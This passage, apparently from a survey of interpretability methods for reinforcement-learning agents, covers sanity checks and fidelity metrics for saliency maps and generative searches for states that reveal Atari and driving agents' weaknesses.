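Researchers can also intervene inside the network instead of changing the game's state. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) removed features from a network, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) intervened on an agent's plan. In the 2025 study, researchers used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the plan from the agent's recurrent layer. Then, in levels designed around a shortcut, they added the internal code for "never" at chosen positions in that layer. The agent formed and carried out the worse plan they had intended. This experiment directly tests the learned representation, the middle part of Atrey and colleagues' template, which researchers have to guess at when they use a saliency map.

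In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) intervene on an agent's actions by adding random disturbances during play, and record the effect on its total reward. They then use these data to learn a much simpler causal model, which should respond to interventions in about the same way as the full system. They prove that, for a certain class of models, exactly one simplification matches perfectly. They used the method to find biases and failure modes in agents that control a pendulum and a table-tennis robot. The method explains why a policy succeeds or fails, not which part of a frame led to one action.

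*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) comes closer to a saliency map. It studies policies that control a robot from several kinds of input, such as camera images and a written instruction. The method divides an episode into phases, replaces some of the inputs in some of the phases, and reruns the whole episode from the same starting state, so an early change can affect everything the robot does and sees afterwards. It credits each input in each phase with its contribution to the task's final success, averaged over random orders as with Shapley values. The resulting map measures an effect on behaviour over the whole episode, whereas an ordinary saliency map measures only the immediate change in the network's output. But the method still replaces inputs instead of changing the robot's surroundings, so its results also depend on the choice of replacement.

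## Do saliency maps reflect what the network has learned?

In the experiments on tunnels and enemies, researchers tested what people had concluded from saliency maps, but assumed that the maps were accurate. Researchers can check that assumption with two computational tests that don't rely on a person's reading of a map. In a sanity check, they scramble the network's weights and measure whether the map changes. In an insertion test, they start from a fully covered frame, uncover the pixels in the order the map ranks them, and measure how quickly the network's output recovers.

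### Scrambling the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains a trained network should therefore change a lot when random numbers replace those weights. They tested this only on image classifiers. They randomised the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. They compared each new map with the original using several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

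Plain gradient maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. These last two methods can't show what a network has learned, because their maps look almost the same when it has learned nothing.

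Two other methods, integrated gradients and the simpler gradient times input, gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores also stayed similar, but when the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The image shows through because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value. This effect was strongest for images with a background of zero, so on a mostly black Atari screen such a map would probably outline the objects even for an untrained agent.

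Adebayo and colleagues found that the failed maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A calculation for a network with one convolutional layer suggests why. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are switched on. Across a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant, and it changes only at an edge. A person who sees the edges of the right object highlighted can easily take this as evidence that the network recognised the object.

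*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the test depends on the images, so the earlier result on guided backpropagation is less conclusive than it first appeared. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those for a random network. When an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, which would make their maps similar. Atari screens are more like the images with several objects.

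Passing the check is weak evidence that a saliency map reflects what the network has learned. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because the speckle would change with the weights.

### The same check on Atari agents

As far as Huber and colleagues knew, no one had run a sanity check on perturbation methods before they ran one on agents. They trained a deep Q-network for each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. For 1,000 states of each game, the researchers drew maps with occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They then randomised the network layer by layer, starting from the output, to see whether the maps changed. They treated a map and its exact negative as the same.

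Most of the methods depended on the network's weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in the earlier tests on classifiers. LIME did badly on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares the edges in two maps. This is probably harmless, because LIME divides a frame into the same superpixels whatever the weights are, so the superpixel borders always match.

The blur method had a more serious problem. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer computes each action's value from the network's internal features. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find the cause. Covering the circles in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. But the maps depended strongly on the output layer once the formula, which adds up squared changes over all actions, was replaced with the one used for occlusion, which records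 only the change for the chosen action.

They conclude that the problem comes from counting all the actions, which supports the objection behind SARFA. But the new formula also drops the squaring, so the experiment can't separate the effect of counting all the actions from the effect of squaring. A squared score tends to be high wherever the last hidden layer responds strongly, almost regardless of the output weights. When those weights change, a signed score can flip from positive to negative in one place but not in another.

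The finding also concerns Q-values, while Greydanus and colleagues designed their formula for the logits of actor-critic agents. Their maps did distinguish agents that relied on hint pixels from those that didn't, so the maps depend on some of what a network has learned.

### Uncovering the frame

A map may depend on the weights and still rank the pixels wrongly. The insertion test checks the ranking by uncovering the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring the network's output at each step. Suppose an output is 10 for the full frame and 0 for a blank one, and four regions contribute 6, 3, 1 and 0. Uncovering them in that order gives outputs of 6, 9, 10 and 10, an average of 8.75. The reverse order gives 0, 1, 4 and 10, an average of 3.75. The average corresponds to the area under the curve of outputs, so a better ranking gives a larger area. A deletion test covers the highest-ranked pixels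 first, and a faster fall in the output indicates a better ranking.

Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion closely resembles how perturbation methods make their maps. At each step they uncovered 84 pixel positions, about 1.2% of the frame, and ran the agent again.

The researchers measured the value of the situation and the choice of action separately. They approximated the state value with the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the full frame. For the choice of action, they used the advantage, which is the chosen action's Q-value minus the unweighted average Q-value over all actions.

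The other was what should cover the pixels. They ran every test once with black and once with random noise.

### Scores for the Pac-Man agent

The table gives the average area for 1,000 states of Ms. Pac-Man. A higher area is better, and the random maps show what a method can score without any information about the agent. The researchers added the last two rows afterwards to see how changing a method's perturbation affects its score.

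| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, three versions | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.46 to 0.67 | −0.44 to −0.36 |
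| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

When parts of the input were covered in black, SARFA best identified what mattered to the choice of action, and occlusion best identified what mattered to the Q-value. When they were covered with noise instead, both methods scored below random maps on both measures. On advantage, random maps scored −0.22 and SARFA scored −0.74.

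Frostbite showed a similar pattern with black covering. Occlusion scored 5.65 on the Q-value, compared with 0.51 for random maps, and SARFA scored 1.22 on advantage, compared with 0.16. SARFA also scored highest on advantage in Space Invaders, with 0.59 compared with 0.13. Breakout was the exception, because a version of LIME scored highest on both measures.

Under noise, random maps had the highest advantage score of the original methods in both Frostbite and Space Invaders. Their lead in Space Invaders was negligible, at 0.89 against 0.87 with standard deviations around 4. The gap between SARFA and random maps in Pac-Man is much too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the 1,000 states came from one stream of play and many were similar, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would. Each game also had only one agent.

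### Why no method won everywhere

This is partly because explaining the Q-value is different from explaining the advantage. SARFA's formula targets only the choice of action, so its low Q-value score should be expected.

The displayed game score illustrates the difference. In the Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never marked the score as relevant, while all the other methods frequently did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but under Pac-Man's rules a player doesn't need it to choose a move. So when a map of Q-values highlights the score, the score may affect the agent's estimate of the state value but not its next move. This observation covers only some maps, though, and an agent can use the score in ways the rules don't require. In Amidar, changing the displayed score made an agent play worse.

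The scores also depend on what is used to cover parts of the image. Occlusion with black patches scored 3.08 when the test also used black, and 0.54 when it used noise. With grey patches the scores reversed, to 0.32 for the black test and 2.98 for the noise test. Grey probably suits noise because random brightness values average out to mid-grey. SARFA's scores reversed in the same way when blurred circles replaced black ones.

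Huber and colleagues also tuned every method to do well on both coverings and both outputs at once, but no setting that took less than three seconds per map succeeded. RISE came closest to doing reasonably well on every measure, but was far behind the best method on each. They conclude that no method can show in general which region was most relevant to the agent's decision. SARFA with black circles shows only which objects in Pac-Man affected the choice of action by being there.

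The scoring may also have put the blur method at a disadvantage. The method squares every change, so it ranks a ghost that lowers the Q-value as high as a pellet that raises it by the same amount. The test then uncovers the ghost early, which holds the curve down. The other methods keep the sign, so the test uncovers the ghost last. The blur method's score of 0.66 may therefore be due more to the lost sign than to a failure to find the pixels that matter.

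### Frames the agent has never seen

Every insertion curve for the Q-value ends at 1, because the researchers divided by the value of the full frame. An average of 3.08 is only possible if the agent often valued partly covered screens far above the real one. Those high values could be reasonable, since a Pac-Man screen with its ghosts still covered does look better for the player. States with a low original value also push the average up, because dividing by a small number inflates their scores.

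But the agent may also be responding to a kind of image that never appeared in training. Training doesn't determine what a network should output for a screen of black or noise with a few pixels showing. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave the fully covered frame a higher value than the original frame, and sometimes a strongly negative value. When they tried rescaling each curve from 0 to 1, a high value for the covered frame turned the curve upside down. With rescaling, the standard deviation of the advantage scores was up to 165, compared with at most 1.42 without it.

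Perturbation methods share this flaw, because they also feed the network altered frames. When a method and its test use the same strange patches, the method can predict the test's results without revealing much about ordinary play. A high score then shows that the map correctly describes the network's response to black patches. This is still useful in Pac-Man, because covering an object with a black patch is roughly the same as removing it. Noise doesn't correspond to anything that happens in the game, so the poor results under noise matter less.

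### Do different tests agree?

Before the Atari study, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had examined the reliability of such scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). Using one classifier for small colour images, with 86% accuracy, they scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. They covered pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

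When the most relevant pixels were covered first, gradient times input ranked first if the covering was the average colour, and SHAP ranked first if it was random colours. Covering the least relevant pixels first produced nearly the opposite ranking, with the edge detector, which uses no information about the network, among the best methods. The two rankings should have matched, since a good map identifies both the most and the least relevant pixels.

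The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means that every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 means chance, the highest agreement was 0.48, and values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. So even a method with a good average may give a poor map of the particular decision someone wants to understand. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied a single model, and that their results show what can go wrong rather than what always does. The Atari results show that rankings can also be unreliable for agents, and that the choice between Q-value and advantage is another setting that can change which method ranks best.

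### Newer work on fidelity metrics

Recent work confirms that the choice of covering affects the results, but most of it concerns classifiers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) ran deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When patches were replaced with an extreme dark value, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random map 0.355, so the test barely separated them. The network was a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can be made to skip some of them. When it skipped the patches instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random map 0.512.

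Skipping avoids strange colours, but the convolutional networks in most Atari studies have no equivalent option. The scan classifier was also right only 57% of the time, and Poolpol and colleagues don't know whether the methods would rank the same with a more accurate classifier.

A more modest remedy for agents is to replace the removed pixels with a value that suits the game. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes insertion and deletion tests on reinforcement-learning policies in four environments, with a separate reference value for each. This makes the altered frames less odd, but the score still depends on the chosen value.

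Other work optimises saliency maps for the metrics themselves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and evaluates it with two kinds of covering because the scores are sensitive to such settings. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) bring ten fidelity metrics into one framework. They prove that a map that is optimal in a certain sense would be optimal on all ten, and train a network to approximate it. DeepFaith had the best overall scores across 12 tasks with images, text and tables.

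The proof assumes that such a map exists, and it may not. The map would have to give every group of features a total score that matches the effect of removing that group. In the example of the two warning lights, removing either one changes nothing, so each should score zero. But removing both stops the agent from braking, so their scores should add up to more than zero, which is impossible if each is zero. The proof also assumes that a way of removing features has already been chosen, so it doesn't show whether to replace them with black or with noise.

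If a method was trained on a metric, a high score on that metric is not independent evidence of fidelity. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests this problem by optimising the insertion curve and then examining the network's hidden layers. It argues that a few retained pixels can restore the output through different internal computations from those the network used on the full image, and that even blank black inputs can produce high confidence. Huber and colleagues' results carry a milder form of the same risk, because they tuned each method's settings with the insertion test they then used to compare the methods.

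*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that insertion and deletion tests don't measure whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one, which an explanation should do. For agents, measuring the advantage partly meets this objection, because it compares the chosen action with the average of all actions, though not with a specific alternative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, because no single metric should be treated as authoritative.

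One way to avoid unfamiliar images is to retrain the network on covered images and measure how much accuracy it loses. Tomsett and colleagues left retraining out of their study because it takes a great deal of computation and can only score a method as a whole, not a single map. For an agent, it would mean repeating the full training, and the new agent might learn a different strategy.

To test fidelity directly, researchers need a network whose reasons they already know. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build such networks but succeeded only with very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones. Huber and colleagues see no obvious way to build one for agents, which have no fixed dataset to modify and may respond to an added feature over many steps. The hint-pixel experiment avoided this problem because its agents copied an expert's moves, which provided both a dataset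 and a known answer.

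## How is a generative model trained to question a policy?

A saliency map explains an agent's decision in only one frame, which a researcher has to choose beforehand. Episodes run to thousands of frames, most of them uneventful, and the agent's worst mistake may come in a situation that nobody thought to examine. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) starts from a behaviour instead and generates screens that produce it.

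A simpler option is to search recordings of the agent's play. This requires a definition of which states deserve attention.

### Searching recorded play for critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people an agent's critical states, those in which it matters greatly which action the agent takes. For example, a car is in a critical state when the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, because it must slow down at once. On an empty highway, the car can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence.

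They give two definitions. A state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold $t$, or if the best action value exceeds the average action value by more than a threshold:

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) < t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Here $m$ is the number of actions, and entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over them. With three actions, the entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same one and about 1.10 if it takes each a third of the time.

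The entropy definition only works for an agent that acts at random when the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training often produces an agent that almost always takes its top-rated action, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for entropy to the reward. Even then, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command above 1 as 1, the policy can scatter its commands above that limit and have high entropy even though the car always steers the same way.

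Other researchers measure the gap between action values differently. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses as a baseline, subtracts the worst action value from the best. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) subtracts the second-best value from the best. The made-up values below show how much this choice affects which states rank highest.

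| Situation | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe moves, one fatal | 10, 10, −5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| One safe move, two fatal | 10, −5, −5 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Nothing at stake | 10, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the best and worst actions is the same in the first two situations, although only the second leaves the agent a single safe action. The gap between the best and second-best actions makes the first situation look unimportant, which would hide a fatal move from someone who wants to know whether the agent avoids it.

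The highest-scoring states in a recording are often nearly identical. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps and kept the 1,000 most critical. They sorted these into ten clusters by the activity of the network's last hidden layer, then showed the most critical state from each cluster. HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent plays, replacing the least important state whenever a more important one appears. It also includes the moments before and after each state. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so a less important but different state can stay.

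A recording contains only the situations that the agent reached, and a competent agent rarely reaches dangerous ones. All these scores also come from the agent's own outputs. If those outputs don't reflect the danger of a situation, the action values there will be close together and the search will miss it. Generating new states can help find situations missing from the recording, but not dangers missing from the agent's outputs, because the generator's search uses the same outputs.

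### Why searching over pixels fails

Researchers had already generated inputs for image classifiers. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the aim as finding out what a network, or part of one, is looking for by generating examples. The usual technique is activation maximisation. It starts from an image $I$ of random noise, picks an output $F$ of the network, and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the output:

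$$I \leftarrow I + \varepsilon \frac{\partial F}{\partial I}$$

The derivative is the one a gradient saliency map displays, and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes.

Nothing in this procedure keeps the image realistic. An 84 by 84 Atari frame has 7,056 grey values, and almost every combination of them is a picture that no game would show. The search tends to end at a fooling example, an image that produces a high output without resembling any image the network was trained on. Image researchers make this less likely by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the image between steps, or randomly shifting, rotating and scaling it, so that only robust patterns remain.

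Rupprecht and colleagues tried these remedies on a deep Q-network, and the images still looked nothing like game screens. They conclude that the features in such networks are too simple to reconstruct a meaningful frame. This fits the suspicion in *Understanding RL Vision* that the CoinRun network relies on small configurations of pixels. A network can play Pong by telling one Pong frame from another, without representing what makes a frame look like Pong.

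Activation maximisation sometimes produces readable images, though. Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, applied it to agents trained with several algorithms. For Seaquest, images that maximised the outputs of a deep Q-network were unreadable, but an image for one output of Rainbow, a more elaborate descendant of the deep Q-network, seemed to show the seabed and possible positions of the submarine. Rainbow's outputs are probabilities of different amounts of future reward, and this one in effect represented a low reward. In Freeway, a hidden unit of a Rainbow agent appeared to respond to the lanes of the road. These are single examples from representative runs, so they show only that readable images are possible. Petroski Such and colleagues suggest constraining the search with a generative model of Atari frames.

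### Training the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues use such a model. They search by adjusting a short code that a generator turns into a frame, rather than adjusting thousands of pixels. If the generator has learned to produce only plausible frames, the search can't produce noise. The formulas and settings that follow come from the April 2019 version of their paper, which they published at the ICLR conference in 2020 with the same abstract.

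The generator is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a frame $s$ into 100 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the frame from them. For each number the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range:

$$\text{code} = \mu + \sigma \odot z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The decoder therefore receives many slightly different codes for one frame and is trained to turn all of them into nearly the same picture. As a result, small changes to a code produce small changes in the picture, which a gradual search depends on.

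The training data are 10,000 frames of the agent's own play, equal to five of the episodes that Greydanus and colleagues watched. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time while recording, which brings in some situations that its own choices would avoid. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\, \mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(s),\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

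with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$ in every experiment. Here $f(s)$ is the encoder's output.

**Reconstruction.** The loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ measures how far the rebuilt frame $\hat{s}$ is from the original. An ordinary variational autoencoder counts every pixel equally, which is disastrous for games. A ball of four pixels makes up less than 0.06% of an 84 by 84 frame, so a generator that leaves it out loses almost nothing, while a player who can't see it loses the game. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weight each pixel's error by a saliency map of the agent. Written pixel by pixel, the loss is

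$$\mathcal{L}_p(s) = \sum_i w_i\, (\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{|\nabla \pi(s)_i|}{\sum_j |\nabla \pi(s)_j|}$$

The gradients come from guided backpropagation. If 20% of the saliency map's total weight falls on the four-pixel ball, an error there counts about 350 times as much as it would if all pixels were weighted equally. In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

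Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a classifier's weights. That matters less here, because Rupprecht and colleagues don't use the map as an explanation. Even a map that did little more than outline small objects would stop the generator from losing them. But if the map gives an object little weight, training does little to make the generator draw it well. When that object is missing from the generated screens, it may have little effect on the agent's decisions, or the generator may have failed to learn it.

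**Agreement with the agent.** The second loss compares the agent's outputs on the real frame and on the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L}_a(s) = \big\lVert A(s) - A(\hat{s}) \big\rVert^2$$

For a deep Q-network, $A(s)$ is the list of action values. If they are 6, 2 and 4 on the real frame and 5, 3 and 4 on the copy, the loss is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. This loss penalises flaws that a person may not notice but that change the agent's response. It could also reward a copy in which the objects are wrong but a faint pattern produces the right action values. The reconstruction loss discourages this, but only where the saliency weights are high.

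$\mathcal{L}_a$ is measured in squared action values, so its influence depends on the scale of the rewards. If one game's action values are ten times larger than another's, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much to the loss. A single $\eta$ therefore gives this loss different importance in different games, unless the rewards are put on a common scale.

**Codes close to a Gaussian.** The third loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For each of the 100 numbers it equals

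$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

This penalty is 0 when the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. It rises to 2 if the mean moves to 2 and the spread stays at 1, and to about 1.8 if the mean stays at 0 and the spread shrinks to 0.1. The penalty keeps the codes of real frames packed around zero with few gaps between them. A random draw from the Gaussian is then likely to decode into something like a game screen, so it is a sensible starting point for the search.

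The encoder has four convolutional stages, each of which halves the height and width of its input, and the decoder reverses them. Training goes through the 10,000 frames 2,000 times in batches of 16, which makes 1.25 million updates and takes about four hours on one graphics card. The data and two of the losses depend on the agent, so studying another agent requires training a new generator.

### Searching for a code

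With training finished, the researcher writes the question as a target function $T$ and searches for a code that answers it. The search lowers

$$E(x) = T\big(A(g(x,z))\big) + \alpha R(x)$$

where $x = (\mu, \sigma)$ holds the means and spreads of the code, $g$ is the decoder, and $R$ is the same Kullback–Leibler penalty as in training. The factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

The search starts from a random code $x$. The decoder turns $x$ into a colour frame, and a weighted sum of the colour channels converts the frame to the grey image that the agent takes as input. The agent computes its action values, and the target function reduces them to one number. Backpropagation through the agent, the colour conversion and the decoder gives the derivative of that number with respect to $x$, and gradient descent changes $x$ slightly. The agent and the generator stay fixed. After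 many repetitions, the decoder produces a frame on which the agent behaves as the target function requires.

Without the penalty, the search could move the code far from those the decoder was trained on and find fooling examples. A stronger penalty keeps the screens more ordinary but makes the target harder to meet. Each search gives one example, and different starting codes can lead to different screens. Rupprecht and colleagues show four random samples for most games.

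The method works with agents trained by different algorithms. Rupprecht and colleagues applied it to an ACKTR agent, a type of actor-critic agent, without changing any settings. Unlike a blur map, the method needs access to the network's weights.

### Target functions as questions

The simplest target involves a single action. To find screens where the agent assigns a high value to moving left, the researcher sets $T_{\text{left}} = -Q(s, \text{left})$, so that lowering $T_{\text{left}}$ raises that value.

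Other targets use the highest or lowest action value. A plain maximum depends on only one action at a time, so Rupprecht and colleagues use a soft maximum, an average of the action values $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that gives larger values much more weight:

$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

The sharpness $\beta$ controls how closely the soft maximum $T^-(q)$ approximates the true maximum. Negating the input and output of $T^-$ gives a soft minimum, $T^+(q) = -T^-(-q)$. The difference $T^\pm(q) = T^-(q) - T^+(q)$ is a soft version of the gap between the best and worst action values that HIGHLIGHTS uses.

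Take three actions with values 2, 1 and −3, and a sharpness of 1. The weights are $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, which add up to 10.16. The soft maximum is

$$\frac{2 \times 7.39 + 1 \times 2.72 - 3 \times 0.05}{10.16} \approx 1.71$$

The same steps with the signs flipped give a soft minimum of about −2.90, so the gap is about 4.60, compared with a true gap of 5. At a sharpness of 5, the soft maximum is 1.99, almost the true value of 2.

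| Target | Which screens does it look for? | Value for q = (2, 1, −3) | What the search must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_{\text{left}} = -q_{\text{left}}$ | The agent gives moving left a high value | −2, if left is the first action | Minimise |
| $T^-$, soft maximum | Even the best action looks bad | 1.71 | Minimise |
| $T^+$, soft minimum | Even the worst action looks good | −2.90 | Maximise |
| $T^\pm$, gap | One action looks very good and another very bad | 4.60 | Maximise |
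| $S^+$, sum of all values | An action chosen at random would do well | 0 | Maximise |
| $S^-$, minus the sum | An action chosen at random would do badly | 0 | Maximise |

The last column needs care because not all the formulas printed in April 2019 fit the single minimisation that the paper describes. Gradient descent on $E$ gives the intended result for $T_{\text{left}}$ and $T^-$. With the other formulas as printed, it would lower the lowest value further, find screens on which the choice of action hardly matters, and swap the meanings of the two sums. The generated screens that the paper describes match the intended meanings, so the error is probably in the notation, not the experiments. A reimplementation needs a minus sign in front of the last four targets. Rupprecht and colleagues also list a seventh target, $S^\pm$, but give no formula for it.

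### What the targets leave open

An agent can give moving left a high value and still prefer another move. With left listed first, action values of 10, 12 and 11 satisfy $T_{\text{left}}$ better than values of 8, 1 and 0, although left is the best move only in the second case. The search can raise the value of one action by making the whole situation better. The same problem can make a saliency map of Bb6 highlight White's queen. Since the user can choose any target, one remedy is to maximise left's advantage over the plain average of the values, which is −1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

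When even the best action has a low value, the agent expects few points soon, but it isn't necessarily in danger. In the screens that Rupprecht and colleagues show for $T^-$, the submarine in Seaquest is out of oxygen, while the fighter in Kung Fu Master has no enemies in sight and so no points to score. Only near-term points matter much because their Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.95, at which a reward 60 steps away counts less than 5% as much as one received now.

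The effect of the sharpness depends on the units of the action values, a problem SARFA shares. If the three action values were 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03, a sharpness of 1 would weight them almost equally. The soft maximum would be close to their average, zero, and the gap would be about 0.001 instead of 0.05. The search would then target the average value instead of the best one.

For an actor-critic agent, the meaning of a target depends on which of the agent's outputs it uses. Only the differences between logits affect the policy, so a large gap shows a strong preference, but low logits don't indicate how much reward the agent expects. To find screens on which it expects little reward, the researcher has to use the critic's state value.

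### From single screens to sequences

A single generated screen is a poor test of an agent that remembers earlier frames. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, adds that an agent may use the environment as a memory, for instance by leaving an object where the agent will see it later. A gradient can't reveal this because it can't pass through the game's program.

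They therefore train a generator to imitate whole sequences of an agent interacting with its environment. Because the generator is a network, a gradient can pass from a late time step back to the code that produced the sequence, so the targets can also cover behaviour over time. Chiswick and colleagues search for sequences in which the value output is high or low throughout, or rises or falls between the first half and the second. They also search for sequences in which the agent takes a specified series of actions, or in which one unit of its memory is especially active.

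In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on observations together with outcome variables that describe the agent's behaviour, so one latent code represents both. A search through these codes can follow the gradient towards a different outcome, or move step by step from the code of one case towards that of another.

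## What has questioning policies with generated states found, and how far can it be trusted?

Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens for about 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. They found three apparent weaknesses in trained agents by looking at these screens, and checked two of the weaknesses by watching the agent act.

### Running out of air in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface regularly to refill its oxygen, which a meter on the screen shows. The researchers searched for screens on which a deep Q-network gave a high value to each action in turn. For every action, many of these screens had a low or very low meter, though a high value on such a screen makes sense only for moving up. The researchers concluded that the agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen was low. When they let it play, it died mostly from suffocation and not from hitting enemies.

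The screens alone would have been weak evidence. An agent that usually suffocates often has little oxygen left, so the generator probably learned from many frames with low oxygen meters. Random draws from the generator might show low meters too, but the researchers don't report comparing them with the screens the search produced. Even so, if the agent gave much higher values to screens with plenty of oxygen, a search for high values should have moved towards a full meter.

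Errors in drawing the meter also counted for less in the generator's training, because the saliency weighting fell mostly on the submarine and nearby enemies.

The agent's values do seem to fall shortly before the game ends. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for Seaquest screens on which even the best action had a low value, the screens they found showed the agent about to lose. A falling oxygen meter may still have little effect earlier, because the agent's low discount factor gives distant points little weight. If points arrive at a steady rate, dying in 5 steps lowers the value of a situation by 77%, but dying much later hardly lowers it. The values may therefore fall only when it is too late to reach the surface, but the researchers didn't test this.

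### Empty roads and careful pedestrians

The first driving agent learned to go fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for situations in which it would brake, the results prominently featured cars and people, as expected. But one of the three random samples they show for this target is an empty road, which they interpret as a sign that the agent brakes needlessly.

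The paper doesn't report testing whether the agent brakes on empty roads. The published picture also shows only a small part of the agent's input. The agent received eight frames at a time, each with a grey image, a depth map and a segmentation map, which labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The picture shows only the first frame's segmentation map, so a pedestrian could appear in a later frame.

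The researchers deliberately gave the second agent a weakness by training it in a simulator where pedestrians cross only at traffic lights or when no car is coming. They then searched for situations where the agent predicted little future reward. The 16 published samples include red lights, other cars and intersections, but none shows the car about to hit a person. The researchers inferred that the agent had not learned that hitting people is dangerous. When they moved it to a simulator where pedestrians look at their phones and step into the road, it ran people over.

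The samples don't support this inference, because the generator had learned from the same environment and its training frames would have contained few or no near-collisions. The search also favours codes close to those of ordinary frames. The method could therefore fail to produce a collision whatever value the agent would give one. The saliency weighting may have made this worse if pedestrians had little effect on the agent's outputs.

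A later project shows that a generator can miss rare dangers even when its training data include them. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples step by step, to generate sensor errors that lead to collisions. The researchers first trained one model on four traffic scenarios. Collisions were much more frequent in one of them, and the model overlooked collisions with vehicles coming from other directions. The researchers eventually trained a separate model for each scenario.

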